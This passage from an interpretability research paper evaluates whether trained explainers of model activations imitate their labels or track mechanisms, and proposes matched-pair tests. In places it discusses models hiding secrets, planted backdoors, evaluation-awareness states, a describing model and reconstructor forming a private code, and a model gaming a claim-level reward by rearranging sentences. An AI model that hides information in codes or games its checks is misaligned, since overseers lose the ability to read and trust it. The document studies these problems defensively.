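Pepper and colleagues counted the features on which a label and their adapter conflicted completely, meaning that none of the ten texts written from any paraphrase of the label activated the feature, while all ten texts written from one of the adapter's descriptions did. They found 87 such features among 3,243 from Llama Scope (2.7%) and 30 among 4,541 from Goodfire (0.7%). Milder conflicts must be more common. These figures are not enough to calculate $\rho$, because that would require comparing the errors of two methods on the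 same features.

### New methods and new questions

Some tests that seem to hold out only a method also change the question. "Which inputs activate this feature?" and "What happens to the output if this activation changes?" can have different correct answers for the same vector, so two methods that each answer one of them may differ without either being wrong.

| Explainer trained on | Tested on | New question | Source of the test answers |
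|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's feature labels | Another pipeline's labels for the same features | No | A second labelling method, perhaps with shared errors |
| Neuronpedia's feature labels | Whether new texts activate the feature | No | The subject model's activations |
| Neuronpedia's feature labels | The result of a patch | Yes | An experiment on the subject model |
| Questions about system prompts | A secret word that the subject model hides | Yes | The researchers who trained the secret into the model |

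Li and colleagues train separate explainers for feature labels, patching and hints, so their results don't show whether an explainer trained on feature labels can predict the result of a patch. Failure on such a test would be hard to interpret, because the explainer would never have seen that kind of question or the form of its answer. Researchers could first train it on a few hundred patching examples, then compare it with an explainer trained only on those examples. If the explainer that was also trained on feature labels did better, it would have learned something from the labels that applies to patching.

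Karvonen and colleagues tested how the choice of training data affects performance on new questions. They compared an untrained model with oracles trained on three mixtures: questions about system prompts only, those plus classification tasks, and both plus a task of predicting nearby text. The full mixture did best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two.

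If the three trained mixtures were equally good and the twelve results were independent, the full mixture would do best on ten or more of them about once in 1,800 tries. The results aren't independent, since the same few oracles appear in several of them, but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss as chance.

The full mixture is also larger, so Karvonen and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on Qwen3-8B to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. They trained one oracle on 400,000 examples of system-prompt questions and classification, and another on the same number of examples, 60% of which were text prediction. The oracle with more varied training did better on most measures, and the one trained on the full million examples did better still.

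Some of the benefit may be greater stability across learning rates. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions reached 91% on the user-gender audit with its best learning rate, but only 65% with the next best.

In the secret-keeping tests, the correct answers come from how researchers built the models, so an oracle can't gain by copying an interpretability method. But the training answers didn't come from such a method either. The ablation therefore shows that training on varied questions helps an oracle answer new ones, but it doesn't show whether an explainer trained on a method's labels can avoid that method's errors.

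Karvonen and colleagues came closer to that question in a preliminary experiment. They turned each of the roughly 45,000 feature labels that had passed the detection test into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature is related to sports or to libraries. Adding these questions to the oracle's training gave mixed results, and they left the questions out of the final mixture. Producing the labels had cost about $1,000, which was one reason they didn't try more.

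### Explainers that outscore their labels

Li and colleagues' explainer has a slightly higher simulator score than its own training labels (45.1 against 43.3), which a perfect copy of T couldn't have. The standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8, but the scores come from the same features, so a paired comparison is more sensitive. The best explainer for these features, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA (which adjusts a small set of added weights), scores 45.6, significantly higher than the labels on a paired test.

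Pepper and colleagues report larger leads. They trained adapters for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on features from a Goodfire SAE at layer 50 and tested them on held-out features from the same SAE.

| Source of the description | Hit rate in generation scoring | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar plus low-rank adapter | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Scalar adapter | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Label plus five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
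| Label repeated six times | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Untrained method | 48.1% | 0.538 |

Comparing the adapters with paraphrased labels is fairer than comparing them with copies of one label. Every method gets six candidates per feature, but six copies are all the same candidate. With paraphrases, the best adapter's lead falls from 19.7 points to 9.3. The adapter may still have an advantage, because its candidates can be quite different guesses, while paraphrases should all mean the same thing.

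Explainers with trainable language models can also score higher than their labels. Pepper and colleagues trained an activation oracle with LoRA, and its hit rate on Goodfire features from the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 62.3%, compared with 59.2% for the scalar adapter and 56.1% for the paraphrased labels.

There are two ways to read these leads. The explainer may have averaged out random errors in its labels, or it may have recovered facts about the features that T gets wrong consistently. A simplified model, with numbers in place of descriptions, shows how little a lead says about consistent errors. Let the label for a feature be

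$$y = f + b + \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the truth, $b$ is T's consistent error for that kind of feature, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. An explainer trained on many labels learns $f + b$, with some independent error of its own, also with mean zero and with variance $e^2$. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{label: } b^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{explainer: } b^2 + e^2$$

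The explainer is more accurate than its labels whenever $e^2$ is smaller than $\sigma^2$, however large $b$ is, so this can happen even when it copies every consistent mistake in them.

Averaging seems enough to explain Li and colleagues' 1.8 points. Their explainer can adjust all its weights to fit about four million labels, so it has plenty of capacity to learn T's tendencies. Qwen3-8B was trained on the same labels but scored only 40.6, below the labels' own score. Apparently, an explainer has to read the vectors well before averaging can help.

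Averaging explains the lead of Pepper and colleagues' adapters less fully. The untrained method reaches 48.1% at 70B, close to the single label's 50.0%, and it can't have copied T's errors because it was trained on no labels. The scalar adapter adds only 8,193 trained numbers to the same frozen model, far too few to store corrections for particular features. Some of the adapter's lead probably comes from recovering facts, with the labels mainly teaching the model how to answer.

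The event-listener feature fits this reading. Its generic label, which 51 features share, looks more like a systematic error by T than a random one, and the adapter still described the feature correctly. But many other code features presumably have specific labels, so the adapter may have learned the right kind of answer from those. Stronger evidence would come from features that T mislabels the same way on every new set of excerpts.

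### The answers that scored zero

Li and colleagues reviewed 100 answers that had scored zero. The labels were at fault in 43.5% of cases, and the explainer was clearly at fault in about 27%. In another 11%, the judge wrongly rejected a good answer. The remaining 18% involved features active on fewer than one token in 100,000.

Li and colleagues also count these rare features as explainer errors, although they consider them inherently hard to describe. On that count, explainer errors caused about 45% of the zeros, roughly the same share as label errors. More than half of the zeros still came from the labels or the judge, so the score of 76.2 probably understates the explainer's accuracy on these items.

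The review can't show how often the explainer copies T's mistakes, because Li and colleagues sampled only answers that the judge scored zero. An explainer that repeats a wrong label from T gets full marks, so that answer is never in the sample. Reviewing 100 answers with full marks would be more useful here, because the share with wrong labels would estimate how often T is wrong when the explainer agrees with it.

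Because the average score was 76.2 out of 100, at most 23.8% of answers can have scored zero, so the bad labels found among the zeros cover at most about 10% of the test set. On those items, the explainer's description differed from T's label, which is evidence against pure copying. Li and colleagues say the explainer's description was better in some cases, but it wasn't necessarily better in all of them.

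### How independent the scores are

T's labels can still affect the simulator score, because Li and colleagues trained the simulator on them. If Neuronpedia often made the same kind of mistake as it did with the "rather than" feature, the simulator would learn to predict activity on "rather than" from labels about algorithms, and would then give the wrong label a high score.

This shared training probably affects the comparison between the explainer and its labels less, because both use Neuronpedia's kind of wording. It could still account for some of the 1.8 points if the explainer's descriptions are more typical of that wording than individual labels are. The untrained model's score of 36.4 is harder to compare, because its descriptions look different from anything in the simulator's training. Rescoring the descriptions with a simulator trained on another pipeline's labels, or with an ordinary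 language model given only instructions, would help check this.

Detection scoring needs no simulator trained on T's labels, but it still gives labels an advantage over an adapter's explanations. The labelling model wrote each label after seeing text that activates the feature, and the test uses more text of the same kind, whereas an adapter sees only the feature's vector. Generation scoring instead tends to favour narrow descriptions.

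The choice between these scores changes the conclusion for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows results for held-out Llama Scope features.

| Source of the description | Hit rate in generation scoring | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar plus low-rank adapter, trained on Llama Scope labels | 44.6% | 0.722 |
| Scalar adapter, trained on Llama Scope labels | 46.1% | 0.706 |
| Scalar adapter, trained on Goodfire labels | 47.6% | 0.677 |
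| Label repeated six times | 36.6% | 0.722 |
| Label plus five paraphrases | 41.1% | 0.712 |

A researcher who used only generation scoring would conclude that the adapters had improved on their labels, but with detection scoring the best adapter only ties with the labels at 0.722. Generation scoring doesn't always favour the adapters either. On Goodfire features, 89.5% of the features were activated by at least one text from the paraphrased labels, compared with 87.7% for the scalar adapter trained on them.

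The adapter trained on Goodfire's features and labels provides a partial cross-method test, because both the SAE and the labelling pipeline differ from those under test. It has the highest hit rate of the five but the lowest detection score. Its success in generation scoring can't depend on copying habits specific to the Llama Scope labels. Adapters seem to learn somewhat different kinds of description from the two sets of labels, and each kind does better on a different score.

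At 70B, both adapters beat the labels and their paraphrases on both scores. The scores have different biases, so a lead on both is better evidence than a larger lead on only one. But a wrong claim about the feature's effect on the output would not show up in either score.

### Explainers without a labelling method

Natural language autoencoders use the activation itself as the answer key in their main training stage, which seems to avoid the problem of T's errors. However, Šekrst and Geld point out that earlier labels still shape the descriptions in two ways. Before the main stage, the describing model learns to imitate text summaries written by Claude. During the main stage, a penalty keeps its word choices close to the style of those summaries.

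Researchers measure the quality of the rebuilt vectors as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the vector rebuilt from the description, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always returning the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models score between about 0.6 and 0.8. As Šekrst and Geld argue, this score compares vectors rather than claims, so a description can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

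Comparisons with other methods give some support to the descriptions. In one case that Šekrst and Geld discuss, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions mentioned a cached answer, and attribution graphs were consistent with this.

Agreement between methods is less useful when they would all miss the same alternative explanation. The autoencoder's developers used three checks to test descriptions of a model's belief that it was being evaluated. They compared test and deployment transcripts, steered the model, and made the prompts more realistic, and the descriptions changed in the expected direction each time. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but note that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. All three checks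 could therefore be wrong in the same way about whether the state is a belief.

### Testing individual claims

Two audits from 2026 test whether the details in these descriptions matter to the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and activations taken near the end of real user conversations. It scores a description $c$ of an activation $h$ by the cosine similarity $\cos(R(c), h)$, where $R$ is the autoencoder's reconstructor. It then compares each original description's score with the scores of up to eight alternatives.

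| Rival | Share of comparisons the original wins |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of other conversations' activations | 1.00 (320 of 320) |
| The same description with one, two or four claims falsified | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| The same description with one word swapped mechanically | 0.48 to 0.51 |

The falsified descriptions keep 96% to 98% of the original words. One changes only "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user's question. When a falsified description contained a single false claim, the original won 60.2% of comparisons (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which is compatible with guessing.

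One false claim barely lowers the reconstruction score because it moves the reconstructor's vector mostly sideways, neither toward nor away from the true activation. The vector already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word to make a claim false moves the vector by about 1.6 degrees but adds only 0.05 to 0.06 degrees to the miss. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees on average, so the score falls far more for harmless rewording than for a false fact.

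The audit has to assume that the original description is true. If the autoencoder had invented the detail about trademarks, replacing it with "copyright" would only swap one false claim for another, and we would expect a result near chance. The rival descriptions also tested only facts that the conversation settles. The paper lacks the obvious control, in which a model reads the conversation and picks the right description, and it doesn't test claims about the subject model's plans or intentions.

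Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured the same weakness claim by claim, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. The audit rescales the reconstruction's similarity to $\tilde{r}$, so that 0 is what an unrelated activation would get and 1 is perfect. It then changes one claim in a description $z$ to a false alternative, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and measures the drop:

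$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. The descriptions had an average $\tilde{r}$ of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds, because a related control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives about 7.5%, though the control involved broad topics and may not apply to specific claims.

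The two audits reach similar conclusions, but they aren't fully independent, since both use the autoencoder's own reconstructor to read descriptions. Dingeto also trained linear probes on the activations, which were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. Many specific details may therefore be missing from the activations, in which case the describing model has to guess them.

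A reconstructor that trains alongside the describing model can also learn a private code. In an invented example, the describing model writes "silver" for every story about a door, and the reconstructor learns to turn "silver" back into a door. Dingeto looked for such codes in small models trained on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact is known. The codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, and the reconstruction depended on false wording.

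To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the describing model's outputs. For facts conveyed in code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. The same kind of swap could test whether Li and colleagues' simulator has learned its own associations between Neuronpedia's wording and the features.

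The released autoencoder doesn't seem to depend on such codes. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions rewritten by an outside model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, typically lost only 2.1% of the difference between one activation's description and another's. About 5% of the rewrites lost more than a quarter of that difference, for no visible reason. Qwen shares its pretraining with the autoencoder, so the test could have missed conventions common to both.

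Dingeto used a claim-level test as a training reward, trying two ways of rewarding the describing model for grounded clauses. Both raised the reward, but the model did no better on the separate claim-by-claim audit. It had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what counted as a clause in the reward.

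## A test built to separate imitation from mechanism

The lineups in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* keep an activation fixed and change one claim in its description. To separate imitation from mechanism tracking, researchers can instead change what happens inside the subject model while keeping fixed the question and everything an imitator of the training method T could use.

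### Building a pair

Suppose two small transformers read strings of x's and y's and answer "yes" if more than half of the letters are x. In model A, an attention head computes the share of x's, and a later layer checks whether it is above one half. In model B, the head computes the share of y's, and the later layer checks whether it is below one half. The two models give the same answer on every string. On "xxyx", for example, both answer "yes", although A's head outputs 0.75 and B's outputs 0.25.

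Suppose T describes the output unit by the inputs that activate it, and correctly labels it "mostly x" in both models. The researcher then asks the explainer, separately for each model, whether the attention head measures the share of x's. The true answer is yes for A and no for B. The text, the output and T's label are the same for both models, so an explainer that relies only on these has no basis for answering differently.

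The explainer's input does have to differ within the pair. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* has a definition that helps here. Let $\pi$ be one run of a model, $A(\pi)$ the set of statements true of that run, and $X(\pi)$ whatever a reader gets to see of it. The statements that an observation $x$ settles are

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap\,\{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

or in words, those that are true of every run that looks the same to the reader. The text, output and label can't settle the question about the head, because A and B look the same in all of them. But if the explainer received an activation from before the head, A and B could look the same there too, and even a perfect explainer would fail. Researchers can check for this by training a probe on the true answers for other pairs.

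A pair can also consist of two states of one model. Tang and colleagues created such pairs by replacing a neuron's value while keeping the text the same. A matched test would keep only the replacements that leave the output unchanged.

In a study of how models explain their answers, *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) found that interventions need their own control. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was right. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, though the models' explanations rarely mentioned the sentence. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a direction that predicted which option the sentence named, and edited activations along it while the model explained its answer. In the strongest case, this edit had a larger effect than one along a random direction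 with matched geometry, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the original edit's effect.

For a pair of internal states, this suggests editing both, one along the real direction and the other along a scrambled one. If only one were edited, an explainer could pass by detecting the edit. Researchers should also measure the size of the edits, because Eftekharizadeh found that scaling the directions to the same length didn't make the edits equally large.

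### Scoring the pairs

Let $a$ be the probability that the explainer answers "yes" for the member where "yes" is correct, and $b$ the probability that it answers "yes" for the other member. The expected share of items it gets right is

$$\frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

If the explainer's answers don't depend on which member of the pair it sees, then $a = b$ and it gets 50% of answers right, whatever its usual answer is. A pair counts as fully right only if both answers are correct. An explainer that always gives both members the same answer gets 0% of pairs fully right, while one that guesses independently on each member gets $a(1-a)$, at most 25%.

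| Explainer | Items right | Both right | Both wrong | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both members alike | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses each answer at random | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Follows an irrelevant trait that differs within every pair | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Tracks the mechanism in 20% of pairs, answers alike in the rest | 60% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Is right on 90% of items, independently | 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |

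The explainer in the last row gets a pair fully correct with probability 0.81, compared with 0.25 for random guessing, so a fully correct pair favours that explainer by a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1.

Reporting only the pairs an explainer gets fully right can mislead, as the third row shows. If the two models differ in some trait unrelated to the question, such as the size of their weights, an explainer that follows this trait always gives them different answers and gets half of the pairs right by luck, twice the rate for independent guessing. It gets the answers the wrong way round just as often, so researchers should count how many of the pairs with different answers are the right way round. If the answers differ in 12 of 20 pairs and are the right way round in 11 of those 12, luck would do at least as well only 0.3% of the time.

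The order of the options in the question matters too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then repeats the question with the two options swapped and averages the results. A matched test should likewise use both orders for each member of a pair. If A got one order and B the other, an explainer that always picks the first option could get the whole pair right.

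### Existing tests that come close

The closest existing design uses models that hide a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compares three fine-tuned copies of each base model at positions where all three read the same text. At those positions, the explanations named a copy's own word far more often than another copy's, and text inversion can't explain that difference. But the copies behave differently, since each gives hints about its own word, and explanations are scored on naming the word rather than on describing how the model uses it. An explainer could therefore pass by detecting a constant trace of the fine-tuning.

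Scoring only one member would be misleading even here. In a similar test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found the word "book" in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different target word. A high hit rate for the "book" model is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with how often the word appears in the other models' descriptions.

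In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) compared two versions of a small image classifier with their outputs in different orders. Claude Opus 5.5 read all the weights of the first version as plain text, with no tools and no class names. It identified the training data as CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal pictures, with 90% confidence. Ahmed then moved the vehicle outputs from positions 0, 1, 8 and 9 to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy at 82%. Claude still noticed that the four moved outputs belonged together, but its interpretation of every pair of classes it discussed was wrong because it used the names from the standard order.

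Claude would have seemed to read those names from the weights if it had been tested only on the original network. The reordered copy shows that it got the grouping from the weights and the names from memory. Claude wasn't trained as an explainer, and most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, so this is better evidence that the test design works than evidence about explainers in general.

Millicent Li and colleagues propose another variant, which uses inputs that the subject model and the explainer's base model answer differently. If the explainer changes its answer when it receives the subject's activations, it is probably using information from them.

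### Compiled and planted mechanisms

The easiest way to know a model's mechanism is to build the mechanism in. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do, and Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers could produce models A and B by writing two programs for the same task and compiling each one.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained an explainer to read a compiled model's weights and write the original program. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. Functional equivalence can't separate A from B, because their programs are functionally equivalent to each other. An explainer that gave A's program for both would get full marks. Exact reproduction is closer to what a matched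 test needs, though it may penalise harmless differences in how a program is written. The training labels were the true programs, so the explainer had no errors of T to imitate.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits, meaning the components that perform the model's task and the connections between them. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers described in GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary".

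Gupta and colleagues start from a circuit and train a new network to follow it. They run the network on one input, replace one component's activation with its value on another input, and make the same replacement in the circuit. They then train the network to give the same output as the circuit. They also replace components that have no place in the circuit and penalise any change in the output, since those components could otherwise contribute to the computation. They trained the 16 main models until both checks reached 100% on validation data.

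The same procedure could produce matched pairs if researchers trained two networks to use different circuits for one task. Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-discovery methods on their models but no trained explainer, and there doesn't seem to be a published result for one since. They also consider the collection unsuitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions. Yes-or-no questions might partly avoid this problem, because the known circuit determines whether a particular head can affect the output. But an explainer would need new training to read these models. The model for completing names has activations of 64 numbers, compared with 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

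*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports the most extensive test of a trained explainer on planted mechanisms. The explainer is a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B that reads the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. In a first experiment, it had to predict what one block of such a transformer computes from an activation $h$. Its accuracy stalled at 45%. A classifier that saw only $h$ reached 45.1%, because the block adds its result to $h$ and so passes most of $h$ on unchanged. A matched pair with the same $h$ and different weights would have exposed this shortcut, because the explainer would have given the same answer for both.

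They fixed the problem by splitting the calculation into steps, with ordinary code doing the parts between them, and accuracy on unseen models rose to 99%. They then used about 4,400 models to train an explainer to answer questions about ten kinds of planted flaw. They tested it on models with backdoors, which it had never seen. A backdoor makes a model give an attacker's chosen output when a trigger appears in the input.

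The test set had 50 clean models and 50 with backdoors. The explainer's area under the curve was 0.93 on the standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. The clean and backdoored models aren't matched pairs, because a backdoor changes both a model's behaviour and the general statistics of its weights. One of the four kinds comes closer to a match, because Kabra and colleagues trained those models to keep the statistics that simple detectors use close to those of clean models. The explainer scored 0.82 on them, but a hand-made detector still scored 0.80, so the matching was incomplete. Kabra and colleagues conclude that their explainer detects statistical correlates of backdoors rather than the mechanism.

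Other benchmarks plant a behaviour without controlling how the model produces it. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, gives an auditing agent an activation oracle's answers about models with hidden behaviours. The agent can identify a behaviour without knowing anything about the circuit that produces it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) evaluates explanations of circuits, but they come from agents that run experiments rather than from trained explainers. These agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses and failed more often at validating them.

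### What the training method can't see

A matched pair is most informative when T answers the question itself and is wrong about one member. Researchers can find such pairs by starting from a known weakness of T.

Patching and ablation can give wrong results when a model has backup components, which take over when another component fails. Suppose head 1 in model C supplies the answer and head 2 is its backup, while in model D head 2 supplies the answer and head 1 does nothing. Removing head 1 leaves the output unchanged in both models, so T reports that head 1 has no effect, which is true only of D. Researchers can find head 1's actual role by removing it while holding head 2 at its normal value, so that head 2 can't take over. The output then changes only in C. This problem is called self-repair, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), on finding circuits whose components interact, cites work on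 recovering such backups.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on a feature's strongest activations often don't fit its weaker ones. Suppose two features respond most strongly to city names, but only one also responds weakly to river names. T labels both "city names". The question "Is this feature active on river names?" has different answers for the two features, which researchers can check by running the model.

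Pairs like this don't require a planted mechanism, because SAE dictionaries already contain many features with identical labels. The 51 features that share the label about completing a code snippet form 1,275 possible pairs. An explainer that only imitates the label has to describe both features in a pair the same way, although many of the features probably respond to different texts. Many of these pairs have a feature in common, so a good test would take a few pairs from each of many shared labels. This test would check only when a feature is active, not how it affects the output.

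Methods that find circuits can fail in ways we can't detect from their usual score. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares six of them on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. One method, cdt, scored perfectly on an ablation test, in which everything outside its circuit was set to zero. Yet its top heads included none of the 15 that earlier research had identified. Another method, eap-gp, found two-thirds of the 15 but scored only 0.217 on the same test. The list of 15 comes from experiments, so it could be incomplete. But if it is roughly right, an explainer trained on cdt's output would learn to name the wrong heads, and we couldn't tell from the ablation score.

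### Objections and controls

An explainer that passes tests on planted mechanisms might still fail on natural ones. Most weights in a Tracr model are zero, and its features don't share dimensions as they do in ordinary models. Networks written by language models look just as artificial. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two such networks that play Breakout well use only 4% and 6% of their weights, some as large as 1,000. A network trained in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08. Agents could translate the written networks back into programs that matched them in every game state tested, but they probably couldn't do the same for the trained one.

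The gap between planted and natural mechanisms is smaller in some cases. The networks built by Gupta and colleagues have weights much closer to natural ones, and removing their components has effects more like those seen in ordinary networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) starts from ordinarily trained transformers, uses interventions to remove the parts that don't matter, and often recovers a short program. So some natural mechanisms resemble programs, at least in small models.

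Including natural pairs and scoring them separately would control for this. Models that are easier to analyse could provide a step between compiled models and ordinary ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model designed so that single neurons have readable meanings. On 14 of 15 additional prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's behaviour. If an explainer's score falls steadily from compiled models to sparse ones to ordinary ones, its success on compiled models is weak evidence that it will succeed on others.

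A second objection is that the way a model is built may leave a trace that an explainer can read. *The Model Organism Lottery* measures how much this can matter by training models to have three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods that produce each quirk about equally often. It also trains "students", which are models of another architecture, on the outputs of these teachers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the teachers and 16.3% in the students, although each student showed its quirk about as often as its teacher. The paper suggests that the unnatural style of the fine-tuning data leaves a trace that students don't inherit.

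The two models in a matched test might carry different signatures of how they were built, and an explainer could learn to tell them apart by those signatures. To guard against this, researchers should build both mechanisms with each of several methods and keep one method out of the explainer's training. They can also test the explainer on sham pairs, which are two models with the same mechanism built by different methods. The correct answers are the same for both models, but an explainer that relies on signatures will tend to answer differently. Repeating the training with the data in another order is no substitute for varying the construction method, because reordering barely changed the oracles' scores in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

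Failure is also hard to interpret. An explainer may give both members the same answer because it can't read vectors from an unfamiliar model, even if it tracks mechanisms in familiar ones. One control is to ask easier questions about the same vectors, such as whether most of the letters are x. If the explainer fails these too, it can't read the vectors. Another control is to train a second explainer of the same design on the true mechanisms of other models from the same family. If both explainers can answer the easy questions but only the second passes the test, the likely cause is that the first was trained on T's labels. If both fail the test, the result supports only what Eftekharizadeh calls "not established".

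A successful result also needs a control, an explainer trained without the vector, which should do no better than chance. If it does better, something in the question or the text gives the answer away. Researchers should also remove training items that closely resemble one member of a pair and carry a correct label from T, since an explainer could pass by copying that label.

### Counting models instead of prompts

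The error bars on a score depend on what the claim is about. If researchers test an explainer on $k$ models with $m$ prompts each, the standard error for a claim about new models is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread of true scores between models and $\sigma_w$ the spread between prompts within a model. More prompts reduce only the second term. With thousands of prompts on 20 models, the number of units is still 20.

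Treating prompts given to the same model as independent can make the standard error much too small. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on 20 Taboo models. Suppose an oracle is tested with 100 prompts per model, and always succeeds on four of the models and always fails on the other 16. Its accuracy is 20%. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points if all 2,000 prompts are treated as independent, but about 9 points if it is calculated from the spread of the 20 per-model scores.

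A matched test is scored by pair, so 20 models used once each give a sample of only ten. An explainer that guesses independently would get both models right in at least five of the ten pairs about 8% of the time, and in at least six about 2% of the time. Asking about the same pair with a hundred different strings makes that pair's score more precise, but the sample is still ten pairs.

Models can share a hidden word as well as a base model. The 20 copies in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* hide only five words, so a claim about new words has a sample size of five. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* uses 4.7 million explanations in total, but its test on fine-tuned models covers only twelve models, made from four base models and three words. Kabra and colleagues have 100 test models, enough for a fairly precise claim about more models of that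 kind, but all of them are tiny.

### The splits and the matched test compared

In the table, "open" means an explainer could still use the shortcut to raise its score in the usual version of the test. The last column covers traces left by fine-tuning or by planting a mechanism. The matched-pairs row assumes the researchers have checked that both members of each pair share the text, the output and T's label.

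| Test | Label prior | Nearest training item | Text inversion | General knowledge of models | T's systematic errors | Construction trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Open | Partly open | Open if the text contains the answer | Open | Open | Open if researchers planted the facts |
| Held-out features | Open | Open | Closed | Mostly closed | Open | Closed |
| Held-out layers | Open | Open through nearby layers | Closed for features, open for full activations | Mostly closed for features | Open | Closed |
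| Held-out subject models | Open | Open for fine-tuned copies | Open if the text contains the answer | Open | Open if T labels the new items | Open for fine-tuned copies |
| Held-out explanation methods | Partly open | Open | Open if the text contains the answer | Open | Open where the methods share errors | Open if researchers planted the facts |
| Matched pairs | Closed | Open if T labelled similar items correctly | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open without sham pairs |
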